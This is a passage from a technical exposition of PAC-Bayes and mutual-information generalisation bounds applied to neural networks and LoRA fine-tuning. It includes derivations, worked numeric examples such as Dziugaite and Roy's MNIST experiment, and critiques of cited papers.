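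Later methods mainly change how the Gaussian is obtained. *BLoB* (2024) learns the mean and spread together during training instead of adding the spread afterwards. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) goes back to adding the spread after training, with a Gaussian that varies only in directions the adapter already uses. Both add independent Gaussian noise to the entries of $A$ and keep $B$ fixed.

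That choice is reasonable for estimating uncertainty but awkward for measuring information. Training fits $B$ to the data, so a KL divergence computed over $A$ alone leaves out any information $B$ contains about the data. Over the full weight matrix, the posterior has zero variance in most directions, so its KL divergence from any nondegenerate Gaussian prior is infinite.

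## A small network on MNIST: a PAC-Bayes bound from Gaussian weights

A Gaussian distribution over weights can support a guarantee about new data even if it describes the training procedure badly. PAC-Bayes theorems hold for any prior and any posterior, and a poor choice of either only weakens the guarantee. For a long time, the guarantees for neural networks were too weak to be informative. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples, using the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The same calculation can be applied to fine-tuning, but scale becomes a problem.

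### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one source, and the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 (for instance, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). Let $\hat L(w)$ be the average training loss of the weights $w$, and $L(w)$ their expected loss on a new example. For a posterior $Q$, let $\hat L(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ be the averages of these two quantities over weights drawn from $Q$. Fix a prior $P$ before seeing the sample, and choose a failure probability $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

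$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the square-root form, which goes back to McAllester in 1999. Seeger and Langford's tighter form compares the two losses through the KL divergence between two biased coins, $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

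Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give both forms with this logarithmic term, which they credit to Maurer. Using the tighter form requires solving numerically for the largest $L(Q)$ that satisfies it. It improves most on the square-root form when the training loss is small. If the training loss is zero and the right-hand side is 0.02, the tighter form bounds the true loss by 0.0198, while the square-root form bounds it by 0.10.

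The proof has to deal with the fact that someone chose $Q$ after looking at the sample, perhaps precisely because it does well there. For each $w$, let $\varphi(w) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\,\|\,L(w))$, which is large when the training loss is misleading. A change of measure replaces the average of $\varphi$ under $Q$ by an average under the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\ln\frac{e^{\varphi(w)}P(w)}{Q(w)}\Big] \le \ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\varphi(w)}\big].$$

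The inequality is Jensen's: the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.

The next step bounds the exponential moment on the right. Take one fixed $w$ with true error rate $p$, and let $k$ be its number of errors on the sample. Then $k$ has a binomial distribution, and $e^{\varphi(w)}$ is $(k/n)^k(1-k/n)^{n-k}$ divided by $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The probability of $k$ errors contains the same factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, so the unknown error rate cancels:

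$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\varphi(w)}\big] = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\Big(\frac kn\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k} \le n+1.$$

Each of the $n+1$ terms is the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ flips of a coin with bias $k/n$, so none exceeds 1. Maurer's tighter estimate replaces $n+1$ with $2\sqrt n$ and holds for any loss between 0 and 1. At $n = 10{,}000$, this reduces the logarithm of the factor by 3.9 nats.

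Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over weights drawn from $P$. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi}]$ is at most $(n+1)/\delta$, and therefore

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\,\|\,L(w))\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}\quad\text{for every } Q.$$

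Because kl is convex, the kl between the average losses is at most the average kl between the losses, which gives the Seeger–Langford form. The inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$ then gives the square-root form.

The bound's chance of failure depends only on $P$ and the sample, so an analyst can try any number of posteriors on the same data and keep the one with the lowest bound.

The prior cannot depend on the training sample. Suppose a network has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 10,000 images, and the analyst uses the posterior as the prior. The KL divergence and training error are both zero, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives an error bound below 0.1%, although the true error is 50%. The proof fails where it averages over the prior, because the bound on $\mathbb{E}_S[e^{\varphi(w)}]$ holds for weights fixed before drawing the sample, but these weights depend on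 the sample.

The theorem applies to a randomised predictor, which draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction. The noise keeps the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior finite. The guarantee also covers the expected error of one noisy copy, drawn once and then kept, but not the network whose weights are the mean of $Q$. That network often does better. In one experiment by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, it misclassified 5.6% of test images, compared with 9.2% for the randomised predictor.

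### Noisy weights before 2017

Penalizing weights by their KL divergence predates the PAC-Bayes theorem. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed training a network to minimize the sum of its expected error and the number of bits needed to transmit its noisy weights. They used a bits-back argument to explain why that number is the KL divergence.

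A sender and a receiver agree on a prior $P$ and a learning algorithm. The sender trains the network, obtains a posterior $Q$, and uses a string of random bits to pick a weight $w$ from $Q$, to within a fine tolerance $t$. Sending $w$ in a code built for $P$ takes $-\log t - \log P(w)$ bits. The sender also sends the errors that the network makes with this weight, so the receiver can reconstruct all the labels, run the same learning algorithm and recover $Q$. From $Q$ and $w$, the receiver can work out the $-\log t - \log Q(w)$ random bits that the sender used. These bits could have been part of another message, so we subtract them from the message length. The net length for $w$ is $\log Q(w) - \log P(w)$, whose average under $Q$ is the KL divergence.

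For example, the weight from the first section has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean that moved by 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.0001, sending it takes 11.5 bits on average, and the receiver recovers 8.7 bits. The difference is the 2.8 bits that the Gaussian formula gave. A finer tolerance increases the bits sent and the bits recovered equally. Wallace introduced this kind of coding in 1990, according to *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004).

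Hinton and van Camp did not compute a bound on the error. They also let the data determine the mean and variance of the prior, and ignored the few bits needed to send those two numbers. Ignoring them is harmless in a practical training method, but a PAC-Bayes bound has to account for the prior's dependence on the data.

*(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001) combined noisy weights with the PAC-Bayes theorem. Its networks had two hidden units and were trained on 100 or 200 examples. After ordinary training, Langford and Caruana took one weight at a time and searched for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a fixed target of 1% or 5%. They then scaled all the noise levels down together until the network with noise on every weight met the same target. A weight that had little effect on accuracy received a lot of noise and added little to the KL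 divergence. The resulting bounds were non-vacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bounds for a single network without noise. The title refers to the limitation that these bounds apply to a distribution over networks rather than to a single network.

### Dziugaite and Roy's experiment

Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the noise levels at once by gradient descent on the bound. Testing weights one at a time does not work for a large network, because changing almost any single weight leaves the training error unchanged.

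The experiment used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The networks only had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. One network had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights. After training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it had a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%.

The posterior was a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for every weight and no correlations between weights, and its mean started at the trained weights. The prior was $N(w_0, \lambda I)$, where $w_0$ here is the random initialisation. This choice of centre mattered a great deal. Reordering the hidden units changes a network's weights but not its predictions, so each solution has an enormous number of equivalent copies across weight space. The random initialisation in effect picks one ordering, and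 training is unlikely to undo it, so the trained weights lie much closer to $w_0$ than to zero. The prior can be centred at $w_0$ because $w_0$ does not depend on the data.

The prior's variance $\lambda$ needs care because its best value depends on the trained weights. Dziugaite and Roy fixed a grid of values in advance, $\lambda = 0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j = 1, 2, \dots$, and divided the failure probability among them in proportion to $1/j^2$. The bound then holds for all the values at once, and choosing the $j$-th value adds $2\ln j + \ln(\pi^2/6)$ nats to the bound's complexity term. They began the optimisation at $\lambda = e^{-6}$, where this addition is about 12 nats.

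They then ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the means, the variances and $\lambda$ together. At each step they drew one noisy copy of the network, computed a smooth substitute for its training error, and added the square-root penalty. Wider noise reduces the KL divergence but raises the training error, so the optimisation balances the two. For the final bound they switched to the Seeger–Langford form and estimated the noisy network's training error from 150,000 draws.

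| | One hidden layer of 600 units | Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error, ordinary network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Training error, noisy network | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error, noisy network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Certified error | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

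The KL divergence of 5,144 nats is about 0.011 nats per weight. Divided by the number of examples, it is about 0.094, and the largest error rate $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,p) \le 0.094$ is 16.1%. The square-root form gives a looser bound of about 24.5%. Using five times as many weights raised the KL divergence by only two-thirds, so the bound does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Older bounds based on a network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels were vacuous by several orders of magnitude.

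The run with random labels is a useful check, since a correct method cannot certify a network that has only memorised. Its KL divergence was 201,131 nats, more than five times the 55,000 bits (about 38,000 nats) contained in the labels, which shows how loose the Gaussian calculation can be. The optimisation could in principle have reduced the KL divergence to almost nothing by no longer fitting the labels, with an error near 50%, but it stalled at an error of 11.2%.

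The 16.1% bound was never competitive as a practical guarantee, since the 10,000 test images put the noisy network's error near 3.4%, with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point. The bound mattered because it used only the training data. It established that a large region of weight space around the trained network performs nearly as well as the network itself, which is enough to rule out pure memorisation. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2019) reports that Dziugaite and Roy could not scale the approach beyond a simplified MNIST. Fitting a distribution over weights in this way tends to encode them poorly, for reasons that were still unclear.

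### Priors trained on part of the data

Most of the later progress came from training the prior on part of the training data and computing the bound on the rest. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this for the full ten-digit MNIST task. They trained the prior's mean on 30,000 of the 60,000 training images, trained the posterior on all 60,000, and evaluated the bound on the 30,000 not used to train the prior.

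With a random prior, the fully connected network had a certified error of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2%. With the trained prior, the certified error fell to 2.8% and the test error to 2.0%, while the KL divergence per example fell from 0.138 nats to 0.001. A convolutional network had a certified error of 1.6% and a test error of 1.0%.

These certificates are tight mainly because the posterior learned hardly anything beyond the prior. The means of the two trained priors already had test errors of 2.02% and 1.04%, the same as the final randomised predictors. If the fully connected prior mean also misclassified 2.02% of the 30,000 reserved images, using those images as a test set would certify an error of about 2.25% at the same confidence, which is better than the 2.8% certificate. Langford (2005) already recommended such test-set bounds for reporting a classifier's performance. The PAC-Bayes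 bound does have the advantage that the reserved images can still contribute to training.

That advantage is visible on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs. A nine-layer network's prior mean, trained on half the data, had a test error of 25.2%. Of the three training objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, the one that reduced this error most reached 23.1%, but its certificate was 37.3%. The objective with the tightest certificate, 29.0%, had a test error of 25.4%, slightly worse than the prior's. Learning more from the reserved images moved the posterior further from the prior, and the bound increases with that distance.

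*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) extended the approach to six datasets and obtained consistently tight certificates. It also found that regularising the prior during training was important.

### The pretrained model as the prior

Fine-tuning comes with a trained prior that uses up none of the sample. The analyst centres the prior on the pretrained weights and the posterior on the fine-tuned ones. *LENSLLM* (2025) sets up its bound for language models in this way, with noise around each set of weights. If both Gaussians have the covariance $\sigma^2 I$, the spread and precision terms of the KL formula cancel, leaving

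$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a LoRA adapter, the Gaussians usually cover the entries of $A$ and $B$, and $\Delta$ is the change in those entries. Training normally starts from a random $A$ and a zero $B$, so centring the prior on that starting point keeps the random initial values of $A$ from adding to the KL divergence. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which applies this bound to models that handle images and text, equates $\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2$ with $\|BA\|^2$, but the two are not equal in general. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers equal to 0.1, the sum is 0.02 and the squared product is 0.0001, so the substitution would understate the KL divergence by a factor of 200.

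The guarantee no longer follows if the pretraining data included the fine-tuning examples. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state that neither the prior nor the frozen model underneath the adapter may depend on the sample. Developers often cannot check this. For example, a public benchmark may have been on the web when someone collected the pretraining text. In the worst case, the pretrained model has already memorised every label, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the formula still gives an error bound close to zero.

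If the developer knows which examples overlap with the pretraining data, they can still train on them but must leave them out of the bound, which lowers $n$. Examples written after the pretraining data were collected can't have been copied into it, though they may still repeat older material. There is no standard correction for unknown overlap. In a related approach from 2018, Dziugaite and Roy trained a prior on the whole sample and enlarged the bound to compensate. Their training method was meant to limit each example's influence, which ordinary pretraining does not do. Their tightest bound on MNIST error was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%.

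Choosing between pretrained models is a milder problem. If a developer tries 100 models on the sample and keeps the best, a prior that divides its weight equally among the 100 adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the KL divergence. This works only if each model is independent of the sample.

### How much noise the model must tolerate

The formula $\|\Delta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ does not mention the number of weights, which makes it look as though the size of the model is irrelevant. The number of weights comes back through the noise. Suppose a developer has 10,000 fine-tuning examples and wants the square-root form to certify a gap of at most 0.1. Then

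$$\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta} \le 2n \times 0.1^2 = 200.$$

The logarithm takes about 8 nats at $\delta = 0.05$, which leaves about 200 nats for the KL divergence and limits the norm of the update to about $20\sigma$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ trained weights, so its norm is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The table compares the two norms. In the right-hand column, the noisy model makes no training errors and the developer uses the Seeger–Langford form to certify an error of 0.1, which allows a KL divergence of about 1,045 nats.

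| Trained weights | Norm of the noise | Noise ÷ update, square-root form | Noise ÷ update, tighter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $83{,}700\sigma$ | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| 40 million | $6{,}300\sigma$ | 320 | 140 |
| 13 | $3.6\sigma$ | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With 7 billion weights, the noise is roughly 4,000 times as large as the fine-tuning update. The model has to keep working under this noise because the bound contains the noisy model's training error. If fine-tuning moved a typical weight by 0.0001, the noise in each weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. A model whose weights are typically around 0.02 would be unrecognisable with that much noise added.

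Forty million weights is about what a rank-16 LoRA adapter has when it covers all the large matrices of such a model. Noise 300 times the size of the update is still far too much, and LoRA adds a complication, since noise in $A$ multiplies noise in $B$. With 13 weights the noise is smaller than the update, and the model can plausibly tolerate it. Adapters this small do exist: Lamb and colleagues train some with as few as 32 numbers on a model with 8 billion weights. (They avoid noise altogether by using a prior over compressed files, which gives each rounded adapter a positive probability.)

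Ignoring the logarithm, the ratio of noise to update for a gap $g$ is $\sqrt{d/n}/(2g)$, so four times as much data only halves the ratio. For the noise to be no larger than the update at $g = 0.1$, the developer needs 25 examples per trained weight, or 175 billion examples for the full model.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same scaling. It argues that because the KL divergence compatible with a given bound grows in proportion to the number of examples, fine-tuning on a short price history cannot move a model far without hurting generalisation, and it uses this to explain why fine-tuning brought only marginal gains. The bound does not support that explanation, because it is only an upper limit on the error. When the KL divergence is large, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the fine-tuned model may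 still generalise well.

### Unequal noise

The calculation so far gave every weight the same noise in both distributions. An obvious improvement is to reduce the noise where the model is sensitive. If only the posterior changes, each reduction has a price. *FragileFlow* (2026) gives the KL divergence for a prior with variance $\tau^2$ and a posterior with variance $\sigma^2$ in all $d$ weights:

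$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac d2\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\Big).$$

Making the posterior standard deviation half the prior's adds 0.32 nats per weight to the KL divergence, or 2.2 billion nats for 7 billion weights. Even if this term accounted for all 200 nats allowed, the two variances could differ by only about 0.03%.

The posterior can reduce the noise in some directions and not others, as it did for MNIST. Reducing the noise tenfold in one direction adds 1.8 nats to the KL divergence, so 200 nats allow about 110 such reductions. This is enough if the model is sensitive in only about 100 directions and tolerates the full noise in the others. Dziugaite and Roy's 5,144 nats would have allowed about 2,800 such reductions among 471,000 weights.

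Dziugaite and Roy suggested that correlated noise could tighten their bound, because independent noise has to be small wherever several weights depend strongly on each other, even if they could safely vary together. But correlations also increase the KL divergence when the prior has none. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, derive this increase for a posterior in which the weights of different neurons in a layer have the same correlation $\rho$. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the Gaussian formula gives about 400 nats at $\rho = 0.1$. (Their formula gives twice this, because it leaves out the factor of one half in front of the log-determinant.) Correlation tightens the bound only if it allows enough extra noise elsewhere to more than offset this increase.

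Changing the prior and the posterior together gives a much smaller KL divergence. If both have covariance $C$, the divergence is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top C^{-1}\Delta$, with no separate penalty for the shape of $C$, so the noise can be tiny in every direction the update does not use. For an update confined to $k$ known directions, with equal noise in each, the ratio of noise to update is $\sqrt k/20$, which is below 1 for fewer than 400 directions, whatever the size of the model. But the analyst has to identify those directions without looking at the sample. They could come from earlier fine-tuning runs on other data, from a part of the sample that the bound then leaves out, or from the curvature of the loss on independent data. Training a very small adapter avoids the problem, since it fixes the directions in advance and confines the update to them.

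*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) replaces the KL divergence over weights with one between distributions over the data, computed after dividing the space of examples into cells. The bound has no term for the network's width, depth or number of weights. However, the theorem allows any division into cells, and with a single cell the KL divergence is zero, however much the network has memorised. Any protection against memorisation would therefore have to come from the theorem's assumptions about how the predictor depends on the data.

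## Gradient descent with added noise: bounding the mutual information step by step

Unlike PAC-Bayes bounds, mutual-information bounds don't require a choice of prior. One fine-tuning run is not enough to estimate the mutual information, so the analyst has to derive an upper bound on it from how training works. Adding Gaussian noise to every training step makes this possible.

### The bound and its proof

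Russo and Zou introduced the bound in 2016 for a choice among finitely many models. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to any set of weights. For $n$ independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(w) - \hat L(w)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(w;D)}{2n}},$$

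with the mutual information in nats.

The proof can use the same change of measure as the PAC-Bayes theorem, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^\varphi]$, applied to pairs of weights and datasets. Let $Q$ be the distribution of pairs in which the weights were trained on the paired dataset, and let $P$ be the distribution of pairs in which they were trained on an independently drawn one. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = I(w;D)$.

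Now set $\varphi = \lambda(L(w) - \hat L(w))$ for a positive number $\lambda$. In a mismatched pair the weights are independent of the dataset, so $\hat L(w)$ is an average of $n$ independent losses with mean $L(w)$. Hoeffding's lemma then limits $\mathbb{E}_P[e^\varphi]$ to $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$, and the change of measure gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w) - \hat L(w)] \le \frac{I(w;D)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

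The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\,I(w;D)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{I(w;D)/2n}$. Repeating the argument with $-\varphi$ in place of $\varphi$ extends the bound to the absolute value.

The switch from the first section, which fine-tuning sets to the majority of three fair coin flips, shows how tight the bound can be. The majority is wrong on average for a quarter of the training labels and half of new ones, so the gap is 0.25. The mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so the bound is 0.34. If training is noisy and sets the switch to the majority only nine times in ten, the gap falls to 0.20 and the bound to 0.25.

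Xu and Raginsky's theorem also covers unbounded losses, if large values are no more common than under a Gaussian. This matters for language models because their usual loss, $-\log p$, has no upper limit. Russo and Zou's version uses the mutual information between the chosen model and the training losses of all the candidates. This is never more than $I(w;D)$ but is usually harder to evaluate.

Apart from a logarithmic term, the formula is the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound with the KL divergence averaged over datasets and the best possible prior. The average is also its weakness. A training procedure could memorise completely on one dataset in a hundred and still have a small expected gap. Xu and Raginsky do give a high-probability version, but the information has to be much smaller. For 10,000 examples and a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their formula allows 2.3 nats.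 The PAC-Bayes bound allows a KL divergence of about 192 nats at the same confidence, because it uses the divergence for the dataset at hand. (The two guarantees differ slightly, since Xu and Raginsky's covers a single draw of the weights and the PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over draws.)

### A budget of 289 bits

The bound in expectation guarantees an expected gap of at most $g$ only if the mutual information between the weights and the training data is at most $2ng^2$ nats. For 10,000 examples and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 200 nats, or 289 bits, which is about as much as eighteen 16-bit weights can store.

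The simplest way to bound the mutual information is to count the bits in the file. A LoRA adapter with 40 million weights at 16 bits each has 640 million bits, or 444 million nats. The resulting bound on the gap is about 149, which is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 22 billion examples. Even at 2 bits per weight, the low end of what Tan and colleagues measured in adapters trained to memorise, the bound would be about 53.

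Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, derive a bound of this counting type for LoRA. For an adapter of rank $r$ with $q$ bits per weight and losses between 0 and 1, it reads

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,q\ln 2}{2n}\sum_i\big(d_{\text{in}}^{(i)} + d_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\big)},$$

where the sum runs over the adapted matrices. They use it to argue for freezing $A$ at random values and training only $B$. This removes the $d_{\text{in}}$ terms and, for square matrices, reduces the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

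Their experiments support the recommendation better than the bound does. On LLaMA-2-7B, standard LoRA with rank 32 scored 44.8% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests. Training only $B$ with rank 64, which takes about as many trained weights, scored 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues also found smaller gaps between training and test accuracy when they trained only one of the two matrices. The bound does not explain these smaller gaps. For the adapter with 40 million weights, freezing $A$ would lower it from 149 to 105, and both values are vacuous.

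In another experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different tasks from the same starting point, and the $A$ matrices ended up similar but the $B$ matrices did not. This suggests that $B$ holds most of the information about the data, although a measure of overall similarity could miss many small differences in $A$. If $B$ does hold most of the information, *BLoB* and similar methods add their noise to the less informative matrix.

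### Adding noise at every step

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bound the information through the training steps instead of the file. In the simplest version of their algorithm, known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, step $t$ updates the weights by

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta g_t + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim N(0, s^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient on the examples $Z_t$ chosen for that step. The gradient's norm must not exceed some $L$, which the developer can enforce by shrinking larger gradients. The choice of examples must not depend on the current weights. The loss need not be convex.

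The final weights are a function of the whole path $w_1, \dots, w_T$, and the path depends on the dataset only through the examples used along the way. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the total into steps:

$$I(w_T;D) \le I(w_1,\dots,w_T;\,Z_1,\dots,Z_T) = \sum_{t=1}^T I(w_t;Z_t\,|\,w_{t-1}).$$

Someone who knows $w_{t-1}$ and sees $w_t$ receives the signal $-\eta g_t$ buried in Gaussian noise. Engineers call this a Gaussian channel, and its capacity is well known. The squared length of the signal is at most $\eta^2L^2$. A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given variance, so with $d$ weights the entropy of signal plus noise is at most that of a Gaussian with variance $s^2 + \eta^2L^2/d$ in each direction. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

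$$I(w_t;Z_t\,|\,w_{t-1}) \le \frac d2\ln\Big(1 + \frac{\eta^2L^2}{d\,s^2}\Big) \le \frac{\eta^2L^2}{2s^2}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of weights. With a step size of 0.1, gradients of norm at most 1 and noise of 0.1 per coordinate, each step adds at most half a nat of mutual information. After 1,000 steps the total is at most 500 nats, and with 10,000 examples the expected gap is at most 0.16. Keeping the bound on the gap to 0.1 allows only 200 nats, so training would have to stop after 400 steps.

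The bound is good, but the noise it requires would destroy the model. With 40 million weights, the noise in a single step has a norm of about 630, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.1. In full fine-tuning, the first step would add noise to each weight five times as large as a typical weight of 0.02. Later gradients could in principle correct the damage, but each would move the weights by at most 0.1, and each step would add noise with a norm of 630 or more.

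Spreading the noise over the training run does not reduce the total amount needed compared with the PAC-Bayes calculation. Suppose all 1,000 gradients have norm 1 and point the same way. The total update then has norm 100, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.16$ per weight. The PAC-Bayes formula $\|\Delta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ gives 500 nats, the same as the sum over the steps. In practice the gradients partly cancel, which makes the step-by-step bound worse than the PAC-Bayes one, because it depends on the length of the path rather than the distance between its ends.

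Reducing the noise does not make the bound useful either. If the noise in each step is as long as the gradient step, the capacity formula allows up to $(d/2)\ln 2$ nats per step, or about 14 million for this adapter, and a single step then gives a bound of 26. Pensia and colleagues show the conflict explicitly for convex losses. Their limit on the remaining training error contains the term $ds^2/2\eta$, which is 2 million in the example. After they balance this term against the information, the final bound still contains $\sqrt{d/n}$, so it is small only when there are far more examples than weights.

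Using the worst-case norm $L$ can make the bound looser than necessary because, given $w_{t-1}$, only the part of the gradient that varies with the choice of data reveals anything about the data. If that part had a norm of 0.1 instead of 1, the 500 nats would fall to 5, or the developer could keep the original bound with a tenth of the noise. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work obtained non-vacuous estimates for noisy gradient descent on standard deep-learning benchmarks. But for a gap of 0.1 and an adapter with 40 million weights, a tenfold reduction in noise would still leave it about 30 times as long as the longest possible update.

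Differential privacy gives another bound on the mutual information that does not depend on the number of weights. It requires that replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) recall in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that the mutual information is then at most $\varepsilon^2n/2$ nats, so the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with this bound, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.2, and the developer again has to find a training method that is accurate at this level of privacy.

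### Ordinary stochastic gradient descent

Developers normally fine-tune without added noise, and Pensia and colleagues state that their results do not apply to that case. One way round this is to add the noise only on paper. The analyst imagines a noisy copy of the trained network, bounds the copy's gap through its mutual information, and then accounts for the difference between the copy and the real network:

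$$\text{gap of the real network} \le \text{gap of the noisy copy} + \text{change in true loss} + \text{change in training loss}.$$

Unlike a plain PAC-Bayes bound, this covers the network that the developer deploys. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent in this way, using a noisy algorithm designed to track the real one. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (Wang and Mao, 2021) also uses noisy copies. The noise can no longer damage the model, but it can still make the bound useless, because more noise increases the two changes in loss even as it lowers the information. The method therefore works only if the loss stays nearly constant over a wide region around the trained weights, which it almost certainly does not at 300 times the length of the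 update.

Each step of ordinary training uses a random minibatch of examples, but the resulting noise cannot replace the added noise because it does not cover every direction in weight space. This noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient on the full dataset, so it is always a combination of the gradients of individual examples. At any point in training, 10,000 examples can produce noise in fewer than 10,000 directions. In a model with 40 million weights, that is less than 0.025% of the total. The noise is exactly zero in every remaining direction, which makes the formula $\eta^2L^2/2s^2$ infinite there.

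Minibatch noise is not Gaussian either. A finite dataset has finitely many minibatches, so the noise takes finitely many values. Averages over large batches may still look Gaussian. But late in fine-tuning, the model may fit nearly all the examples while a few mislabelled ones still have large gradients. With small batches, most steps then have little noise and a few have a large jump. The mislabelled examples also determine the directions of the jumps, so the noise itself can reveal data. And if all the randomness comes from a 64-bit seed, it can hide at most 64 bits, as the first section showed.

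*Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) replaces stochastic gradient descent with a stochastic differential equation and derives bounds on the generalisation gap from the path of training and from its end state. The equation includes continuous noise, which the real algorithm lacks. The bounds therefore apply to actual training only to the extent that the equation and the algorithm have the same generalisation gap.

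### Conditional mutual information

Suppose the data are real numbers, and the correct label is "yes" for every number above an unknown cut-off. A learner returns the smallest training example labelled "yes" as its cut-off. The gap is tiny for a large sample, but the mutual information is infinite, as it was for the average of $n$ draws in the first section. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a proof that, for any learner that always chooses a cut-off from the allowed set and fits the training data, some source of data makes the mutual information grow without limit as the number of possible data values increases.

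Their remedy is to ask how well someone could recognise the training data, instead of how well they could reconstruct it. Draw $2n$ examples and arrange them in $n$ pairs. For each pair, flip a fair coin to decide which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the information that the trained weights give about the coin flips $U$ to someone who can see all the pairs $\tilde Z$:

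$$\mathrm{CMI} = I(w;U\,|\,\tilde Z) \le n \text{ bits}.$$

Each example now contributes at most one bit to the CMI, however many decimal places it has. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, with the CMI in nats. With 10,000 examples, a CMI of 50 nats (about 72 bits) therefore limits the expected gap to at most 0.1.

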